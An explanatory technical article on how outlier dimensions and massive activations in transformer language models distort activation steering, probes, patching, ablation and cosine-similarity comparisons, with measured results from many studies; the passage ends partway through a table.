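# How outlier dimensions interfere with activation steering and representation editing

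## Activation editing and the oversized coordinates it meets

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. Researchers often work directly with these vectors to learn what a model has computed, or to change what it does next without retraining it. They read a concept from a vector, add something to it, replace its values with those from another run, or delete part of it. This work is called activation steering and representation editing, and it relies on averages, dot products and lengths. In many models, though, a handful of coordinates are tens to thousands of times larger than the rest, and they can almost entirely determine an average, a dot product or a length.

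The running vector for each token is the *residual stream*. A layer does not overwrite it. The layer reads the vector h, computes something from it, and adds the result:

h′ = h + F(h)

Here F stands for the layer's two blocks, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward network works on each token separately. A *hidden state* is the value of the residual stream for one token after one layer. LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates. Because layers only add to the stream, a large number from one layer stays there until a later layer cancels it.

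Most current models rescale the hidden state before a layer reads it. The usual step, *RMSNorm*, divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all n of them and multiplies it by a learned factor, the gain g:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n)

An older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean. The root mean square is the vector's *norm* (its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) divided by √n.

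### Four operations on a hidden state

*Steering* adds a fixed vector v, the steering vector, at a chosen strength α while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The simplest choice for v is the *mean difference*, the average hidden state on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it: v = μ₊ − μ₋. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) built such vectors for grammar. They subtracted the average hidden state of past-tense words from the average for words ending in "-ing", added the difference to the hidden state of "jumped", and checked whether a classifier now labeled it an "-ing" form.

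A classifier of that sort is a *linear probe*. It scores a hidden state by a dot product with a learned direction w, plus a constant, and a high score counts as evidence that the concept is present:

s = w · h + b

*Activation patching* needs two runs of the model, usually on prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher copies a hidden state, or some other internal value, from run B into the same place in run A and watches how the output changes:

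h(run A) ← h(run B)

*Directional ablation* removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along a direction r of length 1, so that the dot product of the edited state with r is zero:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a median magnitude of about 0.2 and a maximum of 2,622 in a hidden layer of LLaMA2-7B. To see how one such coordinate affects these formulas, take a hidden state with one coordinate at 2,622 and the other 4,095 at 0.2. Its norm is 2,622, but would be 12.8 without the large coordinate. Setting the steering strength to a tenth of the norm may sound cautious, but it adds a vector about twenty times as long as the rest of the state. If a probe has a weight of 0.01 on every coordinate, the large one adds 26 to its score and all the others together add about 8. Before the gain is applied, RMSNorm turns the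 large coordinate into 64 and the others into 0.005, so the next layer reads a vector with almost nothing else in it. Sun and colleagues observed this effect in LLaMA2-7B, where the affected tokens looked like vectors with two non-zero entries after the division.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Papers on the subject use "outlier features", "outlier channels", "rogue dimensions" and "massive activations" loosely, and the words cover at least two phenomena.

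An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate that is large across most tokens. The standard definition comes from work on compressing models to 8-bit arithmetic, where one very large value stretches the numerical range and leaves little precision for the rest. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose these cutoffs by experiment, partly on a model with 125 million parameters. In their large models, the outliers appeared in every layer and at about 75% of positions.

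A *massive activation* is the value of one coordinate at one token. Sun and colleagues apply the term to values above 100 that are also at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude of their hidden state. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 values per layer, and at most four of them qualify. They occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in coordinates 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. The values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

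The tokens that carry massive activations are usually also *attention sinks*, tokens that receive much of the attention whatever they contain. Attention weights sum to one, so an attention head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant, and the first token is the only one available at every position.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the outlier dimensions and the massive activations occupy the same coordinates. They ran the Dettmers test on the two LLaMA2 models, counting a coordinate only if it passed on more than 90 of 100 sequences, and found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B. None of these carries massive activations. This follows partly from the definitions, because a value that is huge at only two of 4,096 tokens falls far short of the test's 6% requirement. The result also shows that coordinates 1415 and 2533 are unremarkable at the other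 tokens, which the definitions don't imply.

Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule, and GPT-2 seems to be an exception. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes coordinates of GPT-2-Medium that stand out at every position, with the most extreme values at the first position. In that model, a single coordinate can apparently both be an outlier dimension and carry a massive activation.

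The right workaround depends on whether the problem is a massive activation or an outlier dimension. A massive activation appears at only a few tokens, so the simple remedy is to leave those tokens alone. In a 20-token prompt, a single value of 2,600 at the first token shifts the average of its coordinate by 130, and dropping that token from the average removes the shift. Dropping tokens doesn't fix an outlier dimension, because it appears in the remaining tokens too. The remedy has to act on coordinates instead, such as *masking* (ignoring the coordinate) or *standardization* (subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation). *Whitening* is a more thorough method that uses the *covariance*, the matrix recording how much each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together, to find new coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

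The coordinate remedies can also backfire on massive activations. Suppose a coordinate is 2,600 at one token in 4,096 and stays near zero at the rest. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 41, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation at the 4,095 tokens that needed no correction.

### How large they get

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 text samples. Twenty models met the Sun criterion somewhere in the network, and in 22 the largest activation was in the residual stream. The table compares some of their peaks with the earlier ones. The medians are only roughly comparable, because Chen and colleagues took the median over the coordinates of the token with the peak, while Sun and colleagues took it over the whole hidden layer.

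| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | Chen and colleagues |
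| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 122 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | Chen and colleagues |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of these peaks. Gemma-2-27B has three times the parameters of Gemma-2-9B but a peak 95 times as high. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward weights, peak much lower than ordinary ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaks at 1,512, compared with 35,328 for Qwen3-32B. Even without editing, activations in the Gemma 3 models overflow the 16-bit format float16, whose maximum is about 65,500. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) therefore had to run those models in 32-bit arithmetic in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*.

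Fixed cutoffs work poorly across such a range. In the layer of Gemma-3-27B-it that Chen and colleagues tabulated, a tenth of all values exceed 316, so a threshold of 6.0 doesn't isolate unusual values. By contrast, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, applied the Dettmers definition to their own 6-billion-parameter models and found no outlier dimensions. Even when they lowered the threshold to 4.2, most of their training variants still had none.

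Li and Subramani report that maximum activation values differ sharply between models, apparently by model family. The values reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed at 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, even in its final layers. In models with large mid-layer values, one or two principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance at those depths. In models without such values, it took hundreds of components to account for that much.

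The Qwen figure agrees with the one from Chen and colleagues. The Llama figure probably reflects the sampling as much as the model. *House of Cards* (2024) documents massive activations in the Llama-3 family at the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker the tokenizer puts before the text, and Sun and colleagues show them in Llama-3-8B as well. Li and Subramani recorded hidden states only at the words they wanted to classify, which would have excluded the marker. Qwen models start without such a marker, so the extreme values fall on the first real word, which can end up in the sample. OLMo-2-7B, whose maxima Li and Subramani also put at 30 to 40, does seem to lack massive activations, since Owen and colleagues included the marker and still found none.

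### The optimizer and the coordinate axes

The large values line up with individual coordinates, which is surprising because no coordinate should matter more than any other direction. One could rotate the whole residual stream, compensate for the rotation in every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that computes the same function. A strong signal should therefore spread over all n coordinates, with each holding about 1/√n of its magnitude. When the coordinates are special, researchers say the model has a *privileged basis*.

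In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic looked for the cause of oversized coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates went above 6. The researchers used kurtosis to measure how heavy the tails of the distribution of coordinate values were. Kurtosis equals 3 for a bell curve, and so for a vector pointing in a random direction. The model's hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

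They then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, so they replaced it with a version that has one gain for the whole vector, but the heavy tails remained. Rounding error might also favor some coordinates, so they rotated a trained model and found only tiny changes in its loss. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the layers and the residual stream. These models performed as well as the baseline, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The remaining candidate was the optimizer, Adam, and they "provisionally" attributed the heavy tails to it.

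Adam is the usual algorithm for training language models. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, then takes a step proportional to m/√v, so each weight gets its own step size. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) shows mathematically that Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes, because squaring the entries of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Plain gradient descent involves no squaring, and its path rotates with the axes. Singh did not measure outlier dimensions, so the argument shows that Adam can favor some coordinates, but not whether it produces the oversized ones.

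Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the optimizer's effect directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The model is tiny, but Kaul and colleagues found the same ordering in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, where kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp, and 3 to 5 with gradient descent. They also built OrthoAdam, which randomly rotates the gradients before computing Adam's statistics and rotates the step back afterwards. It reduced kurtosis to 3.0 with almost the same prediction quality.

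Adam is probably not the only sufficient cause. Kaul and colleagues got the OrthoAdam result with a normalization that had a single gain for all coordinates. When they restored the usual per-coordinate gains, kurtosis went back up to 381 even with OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers survive without per-coordinate gains as long as Adam is present. Together, the experiments suggest that either Adam or per-coordinate gains can produce outlier coordinates, and most models have both.

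A kurtosis of 3 would not rule out problems for activation editing either, because rotating a set of vectors doesn't change their norms or dot products. A model trained with a different optimizer could have one dominant direction spread evenly over thousands of coordinates. That direction would distort the same quantities and be harder to spot or mask.

### The layer where massive activations start

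Massive activations at the first token have a partly separate origin. Kaul and colleagues changed the attention formula so that a head's weights can sum to less than one, which lets it attend to nothing. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, this change alone cut the peak at the first token, averaged over layers, from 7,018 to 1,134, but left the peak at other tokens near 1,000. OrthoAdam alone reduced the peak proportionally more at other tokens (to 433) than at the first (to 4,285). Together, the two changes cut both peaks to about 300. Their effects were less separate in a small Llama-style model, where OrthoAdam made no difference until they combined it with the new attention formula.

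In a trained model, the extreme value often appears within a single layer. In LLaMA2-7B it is absent after layer 1, present after layer 2 and nearly constant until layer 30. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the jump in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Before that layer, the first token looks much like the others. At layer 7, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward network gives the first token an unusually large output because more of that token's content lies in coordinates with large gains. The feed-forward weights then amplify this output to hundreds or thousands of times the size of other tokens. The residual stream carries the result to later layers, where the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports this role for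 the residual stream. In its experiments on networks without residual connections, the extreme values still arose in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones.

Shi and colleagues describe massive activations as emerging at a single layer consistently across model families. Other surveys find more variation. Chen and colleagues see a sudden jump and a plateau in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss but a gradual climb in Gemma and Qwen3.5, and Owen and colleagues show activations in Falcon-2-11B rising in several steps. Where there is a jump, it matters whether an edit comes before or after it. In Qwen3-4B, for example, a steering vector added at layer 10 meets a massive activation, while one added at layer 4 does not.

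Which coordinates become oversized depends on the random seed used in training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed. The three largest at the sink token were coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the copy they followed through training, the set of largest coordinates had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

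A list of coordinates to mask is therefore useless for a separately trained model, even one with the same architecture and data. It should mostly carry over from a base model to its chat version, because Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning left the positions and values largely unchanged. Within the model, massive activations act as near-constant biases on attention, and *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) links outlier dimensions to predicting common words.

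## What happens when an oversized coordinate is set to zero

The simplest way to keep an oversized coordinate out of a calculation is to set it to zero. For most coordinates, doing this to any one of them leaves the model's answers nearly the same, but zeroing a single oversized coordinate can reduce a capable model to guessing.

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, measured how zeroing a single coordinate affects accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They set one coordinate to zero at every layer after the input embedding, scored the model on 50 questions per subject, and repeated this for every coordinate. Within each subject they ranked the coordinates by the accuracy lost, then averaged each coordinate's rank across subjects. Zeroing the top-ranked coordinate lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen-3-8B, slightly below the 25%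 expected from guessing, and from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The loss shrank quickly for lower-ranked coordinates. In Qwen, zeroing the second-ranked coordinate lowered accuracy by 34.6 points, the fifth by 9.9 and the hundredth by 1.3. In Gemma, zeroing the hundredth lowered it by 2.3 points.

These drops are somewhat inflated because the same questions were used to rank the coordinates and to measure the drops. Each question is worth two points, so among thousands of coordinates, zeroing some will appear to hurt accuracy by chance. At the other end of Gemma's ranking, 38 deletions seemed to *improve* accuracy by two points or more. The drop at the hundredth rank may be only noise, but the drop at the top is real. When Roh and colleagues chose coordinates in advance, by their average magnitude on separate questions, zeroing the largest lowered Qwen's accuracy by 37.6 points, zeroing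 the second-largest lowered it by 49.9, and zeroing the fifth-largest lowered it by 0.2.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had found the same fragility in BERT and its relatives, older models that fill in hidden words. In *BERT Busters*, they report that zeroing 24 of RoBERTa's parameters, the gain and the added constant for one coordinate in each of 12 layers, raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Disabling both of the model's outlier coordinates in this way raised it to 7.85, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.00.

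They also varied when they disabled the coordinates. Disabling the two outlier coordinates in a BERT model already fine-tuned for a language task lowered its score by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task. Disabling the same two before fine-tuning lowered it by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, evidently because further training can compensate for the missing coordinates.

### How one coordinate rescales the rest

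Much of the damage comes from the division inside RMSNorm. Take a hidden state with n coordinates, one of size M and the others of typical size s. The root mean square with the large coordinate is √((M² + (n − 1)s²) / n), and without it √((n − 1)s² / n). Zeroing the large coordinate therefore multiplies every other normalized coordinate by the ratio of the two:

k = √(1 + M² / ((n − 1)s²))

If a residual stream vector has 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 1,000, its root mean square is about 15.7. After normalization, the next layer receives each ordinary coordinate as 1/15.7, or about 0.064. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers the root mean square to about 1, so the layer now receives the ordinary coordinates as about 1. Their values in the residual stream haven't changed, but they reach the layer about 15.7 times larger than the inputs its weights learned to handle.

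The formula also shows that deletion is nearly harmless when M is much smaller than √n · s, which is 64 in this example. Deleting a coordinate ten times the typical size increases the others by about 1%, and deleting one 64 times the typical size increases them by 41%. Beyond that, the effect grows almost in proportion to M. With the LLaMA2-7B figures from earlier, deleting a value of 2,622 among values of 0.2 would multiply the others by about 205. However, that model has a second extreme value of 1,547. If both occur at the same token, deleting only the larger one roughly doubles the rest of the vector, because the smaller one still dominates the norm. A test that deletes one coordinate at a time can therefore miss most of the effect of deleting both.

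*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) proves a more general version of this, for the normalized outputs of a kind of attention head without softmax. Split a vector into a large part b that always points the same way and a remainder r at right angles to it. If b is much longer than r, then with all gains equal to 1

RMSNorm(b + r) ≈ √n · (b/‖b‖ + r/‖b‖)

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. In the example above, the error is at most 0.2% of the length of the normalized vector. The first term is a constant and the second is the token's content, divided by the size of the large part. Zeroing b removes the constant and the divisor together.

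Deletion can also do harm indirectly, by stopping a massive activation from forming. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations of LLaMA-3.2-1B to a single input coordinate, number 894, of the feed-forward network in the second layer. At the first token of a random sequence, this coordinate had a normalized value of 8.8, while all the others were below 2. When the researchers fed the network random numbers and moved the largest into position 894, massive activations appeared. Moving it into position 0 or 1742 produced none. They found a gating coordinate in all six models they examined. Zeroing such a coordinate would presumably remove a massive activation in the hundreds, although the coordinate itself looks only moderately large.

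### Replacing the value with its average

A drop in accuracy after zeroing could mean that the coordinate carried information about the text, or that later layers depended on a large constant there. To test which, Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages over other texts, which removes any information specific to the input but keeps the values large. They made the change once, at the layer where the values first appear. Zeroing four values in LLaMA2-7B reduced average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting the same values to their averages left it at 68.94%. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary values had no effect.

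The variation in these values therefore carries almost no information that the tasks depend on. In the approximation above, using the average preserves both the constant and the divisor. Roh and colleagues masked with zeros, so their experiment by itself can't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of losing scale.

Owen and colleagues repeated the comparison on many more models, with the beginning-of-sequence marker included. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The table shows some of their results on Wikipedia text.

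| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
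| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the values with their average is safe in every row, but the effect of zeroing them ranges from no harm to total collapse. All of these models normalize their hidden states, so normalization alone can't explain the differences. Owen and colleagues found no reliable predictor, only a weak tendency for zeroing to do the most harm where the extreme values jump up in the first few layers and then stay level. This may be because they, like Sun and colleagues, zeroed the values at a single layer. Where the outlier builds up over several layers, later layers would restore much of what the edit removed. Falcon-2-11B fits this explanation, since its activations rise in steps and zeroing raised its perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. Gemma-7B is an exception, because its largest jump comes at the last layer and zeroing still ruins the model.

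Other results are also mixed. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that, in models that take images as well as text, suppressing the massive activations at image tokens left behavior nearly unchanged in eight of ten models but substantially changed the free-form answers of the other two. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a method that improves a finished model's performance by masking the affected coordinates. Because the effect of zeroing an outlier is hard to predict, researchers should test it on their particular model before relying on it.

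### Evidence that outliers set the scale

Setting an oversized coordinate to zero rescales the others as a side effect. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that this rescaling is the purpose of outlier dimensions, which they call residual sinks. They propose that a model adjusts the strength of all its other coordinates by making the outliers larger or smaller, and they call this outlier-driven rescaling.

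Part of their evidence comes from the gains that RMSNorm applies after dividing. In one of their models, most gains were near 1, but the gain on coordinate 304, the outlier, fell as low as 0.004. In the example with one coordinate at 1,000, a gain of 0.004 would shrink the normalized outlier from 64 to about 0.26. The outlier would still count at full size in the denominator but add very little to the layer's input.

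Qiu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let r be the outlier's size as a fraction of the whole vector's norm, and suppose its gain is at most ε times the largest gain, g_max. Then

RMS of the output ≤ g_max · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

As the outlier grows, r approaches 1 and the bound shrinks toward ε · g_max. In the example, with g_max equal to 1, the bound is about 0.064, compared with about 1 when there is no outlier.

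Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, found a similar imbalance in the weight matrices of three Llama models and a Qwen model. The matrices that read the residual stream had unusually small weights on the outlier coordinates, with the partial exception of the one that computes attention keys. The matrices that write to the stream did not, and both attention and feed-forward blocks kept adding to the outliers. If later layers barely read a coordinate, losing its direct contribution is unlikely to explain a collapse, but its effect on the normalization denominator still could.

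The most direct test is in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied transformers that generate video by gradually removing noise from tokens representing small patches of it. In these models, one coordinate is especially large at tokens for the first frame and for the borders of later frames. The researchers erased or amplified this coordinate at those tokens and measured how much the next block added to the residual stream there.

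Setting the outlier to zero raised the attention and feed-forward updates to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their normal size. Setting it to 2.5 times its maximum over all video tokens reduced them to 0.50 and 0.52 times normal, respectively. In tokens that were not edited, the attention updates changed only to 1.07 times normal after the first edit and 0.89 times after the second. The feed-forward updates in those tokens stayed about the same, as expected when only attention carries information between tokens. The changes in the edited tokens are far smaller than the 15.7-fold change in the worked example, but they are in the directions the RMSNorm formula predicts, which makes them stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy.

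Rescaling may not be the whole explanation. Roh and colleagues think the large coordinates carry subject knowledge, and some of their evidence suggests this. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, coordinate 2106 responds to biological terms such as "ATP", and coordinate 1046 to numbers and operators. Among coordinates ranked fifth by magnitude, zeroing one chosen for the subject being tested lowered the score by 3.4 points, while zeroing one chosen for another subject lowered it by 1.9. Kovaleva and colleagues had also found that different coordinates matter for different tasks. In BERT, zeroing coordinate 308 lowered the score for judging sentence similarity by 23.4 points and the score for judging grammar by 2.2, while zeroing coordinate 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2.

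The subject-knowledge account explains the very largest coordinates less well. Gemma's top four were the same for biology and mathematics questions. The largest, coordinate 334, responds to topic words with values of about 130 to 150, but it reaches 2,048 at the beginning-of-sequence marker, which has no topic. The same coordinate can evidently set the scale at one token and carry content at another.

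Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why a model would benefit from this kind of rescaling. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* proposes instead that massive activations move hidden states away from points where the network's response changes abruptly, which makes the output less sensitive to small disturbances. In language models, the rise of massive activations during training was closely correlated with resistance to perturbed token embeddings. This is only a correlation, and it is also compatible with rescaling, because a larger denominator shrinks a disturbance in the other coordinates.

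### Training the outliers away

If outliers serve to set a scale, a model that can set the scale another way should need them less. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each on 120 billion tokens.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clip activations at 100 | – | training diverged |
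| Replace RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Suppressing the outliers without a substitute made the model worse. Clipping, which caps activations above a threshold, made training fail when the threshold was 100 or lower. Dynamic Tanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one coordinate can't rescale another. It nearly eliminated the outliers, but the loss rose sharply, and training was stable only at a much lower learning rate.

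The other changes supply the scale by different means. *Gated attention* multiplies attention outputs by learned factors that depend on the input. With it in place, the model could train even with activations clipped at 10. *PreAffine* moves the outlier into the parameters by multiplying each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(λ ⊙ h)

where ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A moderate value in the residual stream can then become large just before the division. In the trained model, λ reached 7.19 for one coordinate, and the gain applied after the division was only 0.06 for the same coordinate. The outlier was still doing its work inside the normalization step, out of sight of anyone who looks only at the residual stream.

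*GatedNorm* instead adds a small network after RMSNorm that computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, so the model can scale down its inputs without using an outlier. The peak fell to 430, and the gain farthest from 1 was 0.73, compared with 0.004 in the baseline. In a model with 24 billion parameters, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

That improvement is weak evidence for the rescaling account, because a separate factor for each coordinate lets the model do more than rescale. A variant with one factor for the whole vector provides stronger evidence, because a single factor can only rescale. This variant reduced the outliers about as much, while performance stayed close to the baseline.

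None of these changes removes outliers completely, and other attempts have also only partly succeeded. Sun and colleagues eliminated massive activations in a small GPT-2 by giving each attention head an extra learned key and value, which absorbed the spare attention that would otherwise go to a real token. Owen and colleagues found that this fix does not work in every model. In a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, they better balanced shrinking the activations against preserving task performance by combining the fix with a method that rescales the weights during training.

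To keep layers from ignoring the outlier coordinates, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama with fixed random feed-forward input matrices that read all coordinates about equally. The largest activation fell from 2,270 to 681, but the model still had 11 outlier coordinates, one more than before, and its attention matrices still ignored them. When the researchers constrained the attention value matrix instead, the largest activation barely changed.

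Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream in two. Layers could write to and erase from a scratch stream, while a protected stream could only accumulate results, and by the end of training the model's output came from the protected stream alone. An outlier still appeared in the protected stream, in the same coordinate as in the scratch stream. This counts against the idea that outliers arise because a single stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final output. At 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate of the protected stream averaged 7.0 times the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 in a standard model, but it was more concentrated on the first token. Penalizing writes to the protected stream concentrated it further.

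Vemula concludes that the outliers are functional. The result fits the rescaling account, because the protected stream passes through an RMSNorm before the output layer, and an outlier there can still set the scale. But another model in the same experiment weakens the case that the outliers are necessary. Normalizing the queries and keys inside attention cut the ratio to 6.8 and removed the concentration on the first token, with about the same perplexity. The models are also small, and Vemula trained only one of each kind.

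### Leaving a coordinate out of a calculation

The harm in all these experiments comes from changing a number that a later layer uses. A researcher can drop coordinate 334 from saved hidden states before computing an average or a distance, or training a probe, without affecting the model. At worst, the calculation misses some information, which is easy to check by running it with and without the coordinate.

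The two operations are easy to confuse in code, because both multiply a vector by a mask m with a 0 at the unwanted coordinate and a 1 everywhere else. In steering, the mask can go in two places:

h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v)

h′ = m ⊙ h + αv

The first line removes the coordinate from the steering vector but leaves its value in the hidden state unchanged. Roh and colleagues use a mask in this position to steer only the large coordinates. The second line removes the coordinate from the hidden state, and in the 4,096-coordinate example the next layer then receives all the other coordinates about 15.7 times too large.

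When an experiment requires removing a massive activation from the running model, replacing it with its average is much safer than setting it to zero. Owen and colleagues computed separate averages for the first token and for later ones, because their typical values differ so much. Permanent removal also requires changing the normalization. *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (2026), which presents a method for shrinking models, includes each coordinate's learned weight in the denominator of RMSNorm, so that the remaining coordinates keep their normalization as others fade to zero. That correction accounts for how many coordinates remain, but it would not by itself replace the scale that a very large coordinate had been setting.

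## Comparing directions by cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two concept directions by their *cosine similarity*, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If a concept's directions in two languages have a high cosine, researchers conclude that the model represents the concept similarly in both. If a steering vector has a cosine near zero with a safety direction, they may conclude that steering with it will not affect safety. Both conclusions assume that the cosine reflects the whole vector.

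The cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors u = (10, 1, 2, −1) and v = (10, −1, −2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.89, although they are exact opposites in three of their four coordinates. Each has a squared norm of 106, so the first coordinate contributes 100/106, or 0.94, to the cosine, and the other three together contribute −0.06. Without the first coordinate, the cosine would be −1.

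A lemma in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows that adding a number C to the same coordinate of two vectors pushes their cosine toward 1 as C grows, and that adding C to a different coordinate in each vector pushes it toward 0, whatever the other coordinates contain. An outlier can therefore hide a real similarity as well as create a false one.

Outlier dimensions can also distort cosine similarities between directions built by subtracting one average from another. The subtraction cancels what the two averages share, but a small relative change in a huge coordinate can still outweigh the differences in all the others. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), researchers extracted a negation direction for each of four languages from Gemma 3 models. A single oversized coordinate dominated the norms of these directions, and in the 4B and 12B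 models it substantially inflated the cosines between languages. The researchers set that coordinate to zero in the saved directions before computing cosines.

### How few coordinates decide the result

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in four older transformers (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran Wikipedia text through the models and averaged the cosine similarities of 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.885, though one might expect a value close to zero for unrelated tokens. Three coordinates supplied 97% of that average.

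Cosines can still be useful when their average is high. If an oversized coordinate had nearly the same value at every token, it would raise all the cosines together and leave their order mostly intact. To see whether the order changed, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and calculated how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained.

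| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variance explained without top one | Variance explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 96.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
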